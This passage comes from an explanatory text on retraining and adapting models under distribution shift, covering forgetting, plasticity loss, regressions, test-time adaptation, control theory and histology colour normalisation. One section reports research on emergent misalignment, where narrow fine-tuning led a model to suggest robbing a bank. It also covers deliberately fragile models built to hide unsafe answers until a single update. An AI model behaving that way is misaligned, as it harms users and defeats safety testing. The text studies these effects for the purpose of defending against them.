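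Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this trade-off when they repeated the 2016 work, under the same title, on sets of rotated and scrambled digits. The penalty greatly reduced forgetting but slightly slowed learning on new tasks.

Large language models forget less than the term "catastrophic forgetting" suggests. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions on 12 benchmarks in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They counted the questions each model answered correctly before further training and incorrectly afterwards, then subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. Training Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions produced 10.8% forgetting overall. Forgetting was 5.9% for science and technology and 25.3% for "culture", although the culture category has only two tests, on sports and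 films. Larger models usually forgot less.

Some of the loss in performance may come from how models format their answers rather than from lost knowledge. Models specialised in programming sometimes wrapped their answers to general questions in code, which made the answers hard to extract. Giving them a few examples of the desired format recovered much of the loss.

How much a model forgets also depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy given answers, while reinforcement learning rewards good answers among those the model produces itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better than fine-tuning when both performed equally well on the new task. They attribute this to reinforcement learning's tendency to find solutions close to the original model, measured by how far the output probabilities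 move. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between this distance and forgetting was only 0.52, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

Averaging the parameters of the old and new models takes little compute, but it doesn't reliably repair the damage from retraining. In Harmon and colleagues' tests, averaging slightly improved one model but made another often repeat words or phrases, typically without giving a final answer.

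### Loss of plasticity

Long training can also make a network worse at learning from new data. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier on thousands of tasks in sequence. Each task was to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well. Accuracy reached up to 88% on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, the network did little better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers, and with some settings it did worse.

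A penalty on large parameters kept the network learning, as did shrink and perturb applied throughout training. Continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny proportion of the least-used units to random values at each step, worked best.

This damage can occur even when the environment stays the same. Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk on a floor with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt. Its training data had kept changing even though the floor had not, because in reinforcement learning the data depend on the robot's own behaviour, which changes as it learns.

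Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting word-embedding tables. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then on the same amount of Chinese, French and five other languages, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned.

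Learning other languages helped with Vietnamese at first, especially in the larger models, but all the models eventually began to learn it more slowly. The decline started immediately in the smallest models and after seven cycles in one with 83 million parameters. The estimated onset was

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83,

where T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of the model therefore delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, but this extrapolates to three times the largest size tested. The effect was also fairly small, and differences between languages often obscured it.

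The researchers found no single cause for the loss of plasticity, a model's ability to learn from new data. Parameters grew, some units became almost inactive, and some attention heads, which select the earlier words a model uses, focused on too few words or too many. None of these changes consistently matched the decline. Three smaller models also lost plasticity when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages.

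Abrupt changes make loss of plasticity worse, according to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026). Liu and Mou made transitions gradual by blending the inputs or labels of successive tasks, or by slowly raising the share of examples from the new task, and this substantially reduced the loss of plasticity. An engineer can use the second method even after a sudden change if the old data are still available, but the model takes longer to reach full performance under the new conditions.

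### New errors on individual cases

Retraining can raise average accuracy while making some formerly correct answers wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls these new errors "negative flips". The next table shows a hypothetical update that raises accuracy from 80% to 82% on 10,000 cases.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 7,500 | 500 | 8,000 |
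| Old model wrong | 700 | 1,300 | 2,000 |
| Total | 8,200 | 1,800 | 10,000 |

Although accuracy rose by two points, 500 of the new model's 1,800 errors are on cases the old model got right. The same two accuracies could occur with anywhere from 0 to 1,800 such errors, so a developer has to compare the models case by case to count them.

New errors matter because people and software adapt to the old model. A doctor who has learned which scans an AI assistant reads well may keep trusting it on those scans after an update, even if the update has made it worse at them. Yan and colleagues note that new errors can also break later processing steps, which is one reason companies seldom update deployed classifiers.

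They measured the problem on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The last column follows from the other three.

| Update | Old error rate | New error rate | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| The same, with focal distillation | 30.24% | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| Larger network | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% |
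| The same, with focal distillation | 30.24% | 26.32% | 2.90% | 6.82% |

In the first row, both training runs used the same data and type of network. The second run ended with different parameters, which gave almost the same error rate but errors on different images. Starting from the old parameters did not prevent new errors either. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) likewise reports many new errors when developers fine-tune a pretrained model again on old and new data together.

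Focal distillation penalises differences between the new model's outputs and the old one's. In these tests, the penalty was six times as heavy on training images that the old model had classified correctly. It cut new errors by 41% for the larger network but lowered accuracy by about half a point. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks, for both the old model and the new one, reduced new errors to 1.70% without losing accuracy, but running 16 networks usually takes too much computation.

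Updating a language model can also introduce errors that the old model did not make. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more of these errors in updates that brought smaller gains, and reduced them by training a small adapter for compatibility with the old model. A drop in average accuracy can understate the damage, because newly correct answers offset some of the new errors. In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), fine-tuning lowered a model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 46.2% to 39.7%, a drop of 6.5 points, but 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong.

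A developer could keep the old model and send it the cases where the new one seems likely to have regressed. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested ways of finding these cases in six updates of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One method ranked the questions on a multiple-choice test from the new model's least confident answer to its most confident. Among questions the old model had answered correctly, a question with a new error ranked above one without 82–85% of the time. But those questions cannot be identified in deployment, and across all questions the figure fell to 59–63%, where chance is 50%. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing the two models' output probabilities often helped more, but no signal worked best everywhere.

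Sending the riskiest 10% of cases to the old model helps only if doing so corrects more answers than it makes wrong. In one test on programming problems, it corrected 29.4% of the new errors and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a net gain of about three problems out of 164.

### Behaviour the update did not target

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and answer honestly, but later fine-tuning for another purpose can weaken these behaviors. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which this happened. Small amounts of harmful data were enough to cause it, and harmless data sometimes did too, especially if the data were unusual or the developer trained on them for too long.

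Training on bad examples in one narrow area can also make a model behave badly in others. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank. Fine-tuning on correct advice did not have this effect.

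OpenAI traced the change to a pattern of internal activity that is normally strongest when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model give bad answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models give fewer of them. The researchers concluded that the narrow training had strengthened a general "misaligned persona".

The damage was easy to reverse in these experiments. A model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code returned to a misalignment score of 0% after 30 more training steps on 120 examples of secure code. The score is the share of the model's answers to a set of open-ended questions that another language model judged to be bad. A score of 0% means that the model's behaviour had recovered on those questions, but it does not show that the model would respond to later training as the original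 would.

### Testing before and after an update

Two models can give identical answers to every input and still respond differently to the same training, so testing their answers beforehand cannot reveal the difference. Suppose each model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Both numbers are 1 in the first model, and they are 10 and 0.1 in the second, so both models return every input unchanged. If each is then trained for one step of gradient descent on a single example with input 1 and correct answer 2, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01, the first model will multiply its inputs by 1.02 and the second by 2.00.

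Bakman and colleagues prove a much stronger version of this. Under mild conditions, for any set of forbidden answers and any training data, there is a model that avoids all the forbidden answers but gives one after a single update. There is also a model with exactly the same outputs before the update that remains safe after it. The number of forbidden answers that can be hidden in a model this way grows with its number of parameters.

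To show that this can happen in language models, the researchers deliberately trained fragile versions of two models, then updated each version once using 32 harmless examples. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B. The last column covers facts about fictional authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten.

| Version | Data for the update | Safe responses to harmful requests | Correct trivia answers | Score on "forgotten" facts |
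|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No update | 97.5% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary | General instructions | 97.3% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Fragile | No update | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0% |
| Fragile | General instructions | 8.5% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Fragile | Mathematics problems | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0% |

The experiment shows that a safety test covers only the exact version tested, though Bakman and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces such fragile models. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model cannot rely on the supplier's results and has to repeat the safety tests, even if its own data have nothing to do with safety. Trying an update on a copy first is useful but can miss the damage. The last row of the table shows that a developer who tried only the mathematics problems would have found little wrong.

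Developers who repeat the same tests after every update may correct only the problems those tests detect, while the rest accumulate. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examined the hypothesis that models drift into misalignment in this way over many modifications. They found mixed evidence and think the hypothesis is probably false for the language models they considered. In their own small experiment, one model hardly drifted, while another became more misaligned and then less so.

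### Approving the model again

All this testing adds to the cost of retraining, and in regulated fields the developer may also need a new approval. In the earlier example, where retraining cost $2,000, the best interval between updates was 20 weeks. If testing and approval raise the cost to $18,000, the best interval becomes 60 weeks, and the average weekly cost of updates and additional errors rises from $200 to $600.

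Under section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a medical device manufacturer can seek advance approval for some changes by submitting a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make changes consistent with it without a new submission. Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their risks and benefits. Such a plan suits foreseeable shifts, such as the arrival of a new type of scanner. It helps least when a shift is unexpected, because a significant change outside the plan generally needs a new submission.

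The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment do not count. The definition covers the whole AI system, not just the model's parameters, so adding a translator in front of a frozen model could also require a new assessment.

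## Updating the model during use without labels

Retraining requires correct answers, or labels, for the new conditions, and these can take weeks to arrive. Test-time adaptation updates the model during use from the incoming inputs alone, so it can begin within seconds of a shift. But nobody tests each new version before it is used to make decisions, and without labels the update has to optimize a substitute for accuracy.

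### Recomputing normalisation statistics

Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers. Such a layer turns each internal feature z into

γ(z − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and training sets the scale γ and the offset β. Engineers normally fix μ and σ at their values for the training data. If fog or camera noise changes the features, later layers then receive values outside their usual range.

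The simplest remedy is to recompute μ and σ on the new inputs. A small batch gives unreliable estimates, so Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, mix the old and new values:

μ = (Nμ_S + nμ_T)/(N + n).

Here n is the number of new images, and N is the weight given to the old mean, expressed as a number of images. The variance is adjusted in the same way. On the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, adjusting both raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, from 39.2% to 48.6% with batches of eight images, and to 50.7% with all 50,000 images of each corruption.

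The method works only when the images in a batch share the same shift. When the researchers mixed the corruptions together, the method lowered the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. It also failed on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 almost always misclassifies.

In the sorting machine, recomputing the mean exactly removes the offset of 1.5 that the fault introduced. But when positive parts become more common, recomputing the mean lowers accuracy, just as the technician's correction of a healthy sensor did.

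### Making predictions more confident

Tent, from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also adjusts γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. It does so by reducing the entropy of the model's predictions. If the model gives class c the probability p_c, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c.

This is 0 when the model is certain and largest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69. For each batch, Tent works as follows:

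1. It recomputes μ and σ in every normalisation layer.
2. It makes its predictions and averages their entropies.
3. It changes γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers this average.
4. It uses the new γ and β from the next batch onwards.

Tent relies on the idea that confident predictions are more often correct. On ImageNet-C, it had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing the statistics alone. It also reduced the error of a model trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, from 18.2% to 10.0%. When the model was trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, which is much harder, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

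### How confidence can reinforce a wrong answer

With two classes, let p be the probability of one of them and z = ln(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds. The slope of the entropy is

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p).

If z is positive, lowering the entropy raises z further. The correct label does not appear in the formula, so the update favours whichever class is already ahead. *CAMA* (2026) also proves that, for any number of classes, a step that lowers the entropy widens the leading class's margin over every other class.

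For a part with reading x, the sorting machine's original model gives log-odds z = 2x that the part is positive. At a reading of 0.75, z is 1.5, which means an 82% chance of a positive part, although the fault has cut the true chance to 18%. One gradient step of size 2 on z lowers the entropy from 0.48 to 0.38 and raises the model's estimate to 88%, making it more confident in an answer that is probably wrong.

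Tent averages over a batch, so parts on opposite sides of the cut pull it in opposite directions. This does not always help, for example when the machine does not recompute the mean and can adjust only its cut.

| Cut | Average entropy | Accuracy with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (best) | 0.36 | 84.1% |
| 0 (original) | 0.27 | 65.1% |
| −1 | 0.14 | 53.3% |
| −2 | 0.05 | 50.3% |

If the cut starts at 0, every reduction in entropy moves it further from its best position, until the machine calls every part positive. Readings are most common around 1.5, where the classes overlap, so a cut there leaves the machine uncertain about many parts.

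The result would be different if the classes lay further apart. With healthy means of −3 and +3, the fault would lower accuracy from 99.9% to 96.7%. Few readings would fall between the two classes, so reducing the entropy would move the cut back up towards 1.5. The method therefore depends on the classes forming separate clusters.

Entropy can also fall without any answer changing. Doubling every log-odds makes all predictions more confident but leaves each part in the same class. *ZeroSiam* (2025) identifies such scaling as one of two shortcuts that lead to collapse; the other is pushing all outputs towards one dominant class.

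### Adapting to one input at a time

*MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) adapts the model to each input separately. It makes several altered copies of an image, for example by rotating it or changing its colours, and averages the model's predictions for them. It then takes one gradient step on all the parameters to reduce the entropy of this average, classifies the original image and resets the parameters, so a bad update cannot affect later images.

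Taking the entropy of the average also rewards agreement between the copies. If the model assigns probability 1 to "cat" for one copy and probability 1 to "dog" for another, each prediction has zero entropy, but their average has an entropy of 0.69.

MEMO reduced the error of a small vision transformer on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, from 52.3% to 43.8%, and on ImageNet-A from 73.9% to 69.8%. Tent raised the same model's error on ImageNet-A to 82.1%. However, MEMO took almost a second per image with 64 copies and about a tenth of a second with four.

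Resetting also discards anything useful the model has learned about the shift. The standard score for ImageNet-C divides a model's error by an older network's, so lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 unadapted, 69.9 with MEMO, 64.7 with Tent reset after every batch, and 54.4 with Tent running continuously. But when Zhang and colleagues let MEMO's updates accumulate in preliminary tests, the model tended to give every image the same label with full confidence.

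### Letting updates accumulate

Continuous updating is risky because each update depends on predictions that earlier updates have altered. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) ran Tent on a sequence of 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100, a collection of small images. Tent's error rate was 37.2% on the first corruption and 90.4% on the last. The unadapted model had an error rate of 41.2% on that last corruption.

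Their own method, CoTTA, keeps two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. At each step:

1. The teacher predicts a probability for each class, which serves as a pseudo-label. If the original model is unsure about the image, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over 32 altered copies.
2. The student updates its parameters to match the pseudo-label.
3. The teacher's parameters move a small part of the way towards the student's.
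4. Each of the student's parameters has a 1% chance of returning to its original value.

The slow-moving teacher keeps one bad batch from changing the pseudo-labels much. Randomly restoring parameters limits long-term drift, since only 37% of them go 100 steps without being reset to their original values. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the error rate was 20.7% with Tent, 18.3% with the teacher alone, 17.4% with the altered copies added and 16.2% with restoration as well. Pseudo-labels have also been useful outside vision, including in decoders of brain signals.

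### Collapse and periodic resets

These tests were too short to show whether CoTTA stays stable. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built a benchmark with 7.5 million images per run, ten times as long as the usual one. Each image has two corruptions, and one gradually replaces another, such as fog turning to rain. They define collapse as accuracy falling below that of the same model without adaptation.

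They also tested RDumb, a deliberately simple method that reduces the entropy of the model's predictions but returns the model to its original parameters every 1,000 steps. RDumb ignores an image if the model's prediction for it is uncertain or similar to the average of earlier predictions. EATA, an earlier method, ignores the same kinds of image but penalizes moving away from the original parameters instead of resetting them.

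| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Normalisation statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent and CoTTA collapsed at every level of difficulty. Recomputing the statistics was stable because it starts afresh with each batch. RDumb did best, and resetting it lost little accuracy because the method adapts quickly. Without resets, its accuracy peaked after about 200 steps and then fell more slowly than it had risen.

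EATA collapsed too with a vision transformer, scoring 38.5% on the medium level, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% for RDumb. But resets do not always help. On the hard level, one of the nine networks tested scored 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% without adaptation.

Later methods have improved on RDumb, mostly by timing resets better. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that one interval is unlikely to suit every case. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets when the predictions show signs of drift, which gained 2 to 3 percentage points over RDumb on the medium level. The method in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) averaged 38.3% when it chose its own reset times, compared with 35.9% at the best fixed interval and 7.7% at the shortest. Resetting too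 often can therefore be as harmful as not resetting.

Many methods also discard inputs that seem unreliable. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) calls this the standard remedy but notes that uncertain inputs are not always harmful. A confidence-based filter also lets through confident mistakes, which do the most damage.

### When recovery is possible

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods developed since CoTTA. It identifies two main dangers, the accumulation of errors and forgetting, which here means losing the general abilities the model had before deployment. Replay is normally unavailable because the deployed system does not have the training data. The survey's definition of the problem also rules out resetting the whole model, so RDumb solves an easier problem than the one many of these methods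 address.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, ask how long a model needs to recover after a shift. Their measure, recovery complexity, is the number of steps after which the model's excess error stays below a target ε, except with a small probability δ at any given step. Their analysis assumes that the substitute loss ψ, such as entropy, points in roughly the same direction as the true loss ℓ:

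∇ψ · ∇ℓ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ,

where α is positive and ζ allows for some misalignment. The sorting machine violates the spirit of this condition, because at a cut of 0 accuracy improves by moving the cut up and entropy improves by moving it down. More data from the same stream would not help.

Even when the condition holds, recovering quickly trades off against reaching a low error. Similar consecutive inputs, such as video frames, slow recovery because they contain less independent information. In Zhou and colleagues' formula, a batch of B inputs counts as only B/C independent ones, where C = 1 + 4√ϱ/(1 − √ϱ) and ϱ measures how slowly the correlation between inputs fades. If ϱ is 0.25, C is 5, and a batch of 64 counts as about 13.

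The theory measures excess error against the nearby model with the lowest substitute loss, not the best possible model. A system can therefore recover by this measure and still be inaccurate.

Mixed shifts cause a further problem, because different inputs need different updates. *MoETTA* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites a strong method whose accuracy fell from 71.3% to 65.9% when corruptions were mixed. It addresses this by giving the model several sets of normalisation parameters and learning which set to use for each image.

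### Different methods for different shifts

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers with a fixed list of classes. CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, can classify images into any classes a user names. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 20 methods on CLIP using the same code. Some methods update parameters, some leave the model frozen and keep a memory of earlier inputs, and others use only the current image.

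The tests covered natural shifts (such as sketches and unusual photographs), fine-grained tasks (such as telling car models or flowers apart), and corrupted images. The table gives average accuracy for selected methods.

| Method | What it does | Natural | Fine-grained | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | Nothing | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| Tent | Updates normalisation layers | 57.6% | 64.3% | 26.9% |
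| DeYO | Updates normalisation layers using selected images | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |
| TPS | Shifts the representation of each class name | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| OnZeta | Tracks how common each class is | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
| ZERO | Combines predictions for altered copies | 60.9% | 64.1% | 23.0% |

No method was best in every case. Updating the normalisation layers worked best on corruptions, probably because noise and blur change the low-level image statistics that these layers control. It added less than one percentage point on natural shifts and fine-grained tasks. The difference between Tent and DeYO, which update the same kind of layer, suggests that which images a method learns from matters as much as which parameters it updates.

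More optimisation brought limited gains for TPT, which adjusts CLIP's text prompt. Using 20 update steps per image instead of one raised accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took 15 times as long. With a single step, using more altered copies of each image raised accuracy by 3.8 points.

Accumulated updates also harmed TPT, which normally resets after every image. When Huang and colleagues removed the resets, its accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%.

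### Adaptive controllers

Control engineers have faced similar instability for decades. An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while running, for example to fly an aircraft in both thin and thick air. Unlike a classifier without labels, it can measure its error, the difference between the desired response and the actual response of the machine it controls. But it can still become unstable if the machine's real dynamics differ from those the designers assumed.

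Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein demonstrated this in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985). In their best-known example, the designer models a machine as one slow component and overlooks two fast ones. The controller multiplies the measured output y by a gain k and feeds it back. In the designer's model, every positive gain is stable. The response of the real machine depends on the roots of

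s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k,

which give growing oscillations once 229 + 458k exceeds 31 × 259, or when k is above about 17.

The ideal gain is 1, far below the limit of 17, but the gain can still drift past that limit. The controller changes the gain k in proportion to the tracking error times y. A persistent oscillating disturbance in the measurement enters both factors, so their product includes the disturbance squared, which is positive on average. The gain therefore slowly rises until it passes 17. As with entropy, the updates can continue in a harmful direction because nothing in the rule stops them.

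An electrical disturbance, not the adaptive controller, started the trouble that led to the crash of an X-15 rocket plane on November 15, 1967. Engineers often cite the crash as a failure of adaptive control. The disturbance degraded the plane's systems during the climb. The plane drifted off its heading, and the pilot, Michael Adams, probably misread an instrument and steered it further off. It then went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

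The plane came out of the spin into a dive, where its adaptive controller, the MH-96, started a sustained pitching oscillation and did not reduce its gain enough as the air grew thicker. This contributed to the plane's breakup, which killed Adams. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft with a more modern adaptive controller, which remained stable in conditions where their version of the MH-96 did not. The analysis by Rohrs and colleagues does not explain the crash, because the MH-96 used a different update rule from those they studied.

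Engineers now use several safeguards that resemble those for learned models.

| Safeguard | Adaptive controller | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded updates | Keeps each gain within fixed limits | Tent changes only γ and β; EATA penalises large changes |
| Pull towards the original | "Leakage" steadily moves gains back | CoTTA restores random parameters |
| Pauses | Stops adapting when the error is small enough to be noise | EATA ignores uncertain inputs |
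| Resets | Restarts adaptation from known settings | RDumb restores the original model |
| Fixed fallback | Switches to gains tested in advance | Returns to the frozen model |

A pull towards the original settings gives weaker protection than a firm limit. Suppose that every second a disturbance adds 0.1 to the gain and leakage removes 1% of the gain's excess over 1. The gain settles at 11, which is safe. If the disturbance adds 0.2 instead, the gain rises towards 21, and the system becomes unstable once it passes 17. A firm limit of 10 would prevent this, but engineers can choose that limit only if they know roughly where instability begins. For a neural network, they have to find a safe range by experiment.

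A fallback also needs a signal to trigger it. A controller can switch when its measured error grows, but a classifier's confidence may rise while its accuracy collapses. Very large parameter values come too late to be a useful warning, because Press and colleagues found that they appeared only after accuracy had collapsed.

An operator can check whether adaptation has made the model less accurate by running the frozen model alongside the adapted one and labeling some recent inputs on which they disagree. If exactly one model is right on each of 20 such inputs, and the frozen model is right on at least 15 of them, the operator has good reason to switch back to it, since two equally accurate models would produce such a result only about 2% of the time.

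## Translating images back to the training distribution

A harmful update to a model can spoil every later prediction. Translation leaves the model unchanged, so if the translator is also frozen, a bad translation affects only one image. The simplest translators correct brightness or colour, and the most elaborate redraw the whole image.

### Correcting colour

If a camera starts halving the brightness of every pixel, doubling the values restores the image, apart from rounding. When nobody knows the size of the change, an engineer can estimate it from the image. Reinhard's method, which *Classification of breast cancer histology images using transfer learning* (2018) applies to microscope images, separates an image into one channel for lightness and two for colour. It then changes each value x in a channel to

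x′ = (x − μ_image) × σ_ref/σ_image + μ_ref,

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation in the new image and in a reference image from the training data. This resembles recomputing a network's normalisation statistics, but it acts on the pixels.

Pathologists stain tissue before examining it. Haematoxylin colours cell nuclei purple-blue and eosin colours most of the rest pink, but the shades depend on the laboratory. For *Staining normalization in histopathology*, Khan, Härkönen and colleagues (2026) sent sections from the same blocks of skin, kidney and colon to 66 laboratories in 11 countries, and the results differed drastically in colour. Stain normalisation corrects for this by converting the images to a common appearance.

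Matching colour statistics assumes that the two images contain similar proportions of each kind of tissue. Suppose nuclei have a darkness of 0.8, on a scale from 0 (white) to 1 (black), and other tissue has a darkness of 0.2. A reference image with 25% nuclei has an average darkness of 0.35. A tumour image with 75% nuclei has an average of 0.65, even if the laboratory stained the sample identically. The two images have the same standard deviation, so Reinhard's method subtracts 0.3 from every pixel in the tumour image. The nuclei fade to 0.5 and the other tissue turns white.

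Macenko's method avoids some of this by separating the stains. It first converts the light I passing through each point into an optical density, −log(I/I₀), where I₀ is the light that would pass through bare glass. The densities of the two stains add up, so the method can estimate how much of each stain every point contains. It then rescales these amounts to match the reference and rebuilds the image with the reference's stain colours.

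Jabar, Torkpour and colleagues whitened certain areas of images, then tested 11 normalisation methods on those images (*A Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Color Normalization Methods in Histopathology*, 2026). Reinhard's method visibly tinted all of the white area, while Macenko's tinted at most 0.16% of it.

Preserving the tissue's structure and matching the reference's colours are separate goals, and a method can score well on structure by changing the image very little. In Khan and colleagues' comparison, a stain-separation method called Vahadane preserved structure best, scoring 0.967 to 0.995 on a scale where 1 means no change, but its colours were further from the reference than those of the untreated images.

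### Whether normalised slides help a frozen model

Normalisation can improve accuracy at a new hospital. *SemaNorm* (Chattoraj, Pratiher and colleagues, 2026) trained tumour classifiers on images from three hospitals and tested them on images from another. Accuracy was 78.1% without normalisation, 83.2% with Reinhard's method, 85.7% with Macenko's and 91.6% with SemaNorm, the paper's own neural network. However, the paper trained a new classifier on normalised images for each method, so the experiment does not show how normalisation affects an existing model.

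Jabar and colleagues also trained a new model for each of their 11 colour-correction methods. The average score for finding and classifying nuclei was between 0.33 and 0.34 with every method. Scores varied much more between datasets, which also differed in tissue type and magnification, neither of which colour correction can fix.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of stain variation and color normalization for prognostic predictions in pathology*, kept their models frozen. The models predicted from slides of lung tumours whether the cancer would later spread to the brain or spinal cord. The same laboratory prepared two batches of slides, about eight months apart, from neighbouring slices of the same tumours. The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a patient whose cancer spread gets a higher score than one whose cancer did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better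 than chance.

Models scored 0.74 to 0.81 on new patients from the batch they were trained on, but only 0.52 to 0.53 on the other batch. Normalising the test slides with Vahadane's method or with CycleGAN, a neural network that translates between two sets of images, did not improve the scores. A model trained on either batch could predict outcomes within it, so both batches contained useful information, but changing the colours did not help the other batch's model use it. The study was small, with 118 patients for training and 36 for testing in each of three rounds. The review *Predicting Response to Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Melanoma* cites a more favourable result, in which Reinhard's method did better than no normalisation.

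Retraining the model is a strong alternative to translating its images. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), a small update using public images made existing pathology models more robust to differences in stains and scanners and improved their results on most tasks.

Normalisation is usually fast, but speed varies greatly between methods. In Jabar and colleagues' tests, the fastest method took 3.6 milliseconds per image tile and the slowest took 4.1 seconds. At those rates, 10,000 tiles would take 36 seconds with the fastest method and about 11 hours with the slowest.

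A system can also learn its own correction during use. Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation*, placed a small trainable network r in front of a classifier and fed the classifier

d(x) = γ[τx + (1 − τ)r(x)] + β.

At first τ and γ are 1 and β is 0, so the image passes through unchanged. The system then adjusts the map to make the classifier's predictions more confident while keeping the mix of predicted classes varied. It also updates the classifier's normalisation layers, which makes it a hybrid of translation and test-time adaptation. Like other test-time adaptation methods, it can reinforce wrong answers.

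### Adding noise and removing it again

Colour correction cannot remove noise or repair a distorted image. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, introduced diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA) for this purpose. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Both the diffusion model and the classifier learn from source images and then stay frozen. For each new image x₀, DDA works as follows:

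1. It adds random noise ε, giving √a·x₀ + √(1 − a)·ε. The more noise steps it applies, the closer a gets to 0.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise over the same number of steps. Since it has learned only from source images, it tends to fill in details typical of them.
3. After each step, DDA compares the original image with the current estimate of the finished one. It shrinks and re-enlarges both, which leaves only their coarse structure, and adjusts the estimate to reduce the difference.
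4. The classifier judges both the original and the translated image, and DDA averages the two sets of probabilities.

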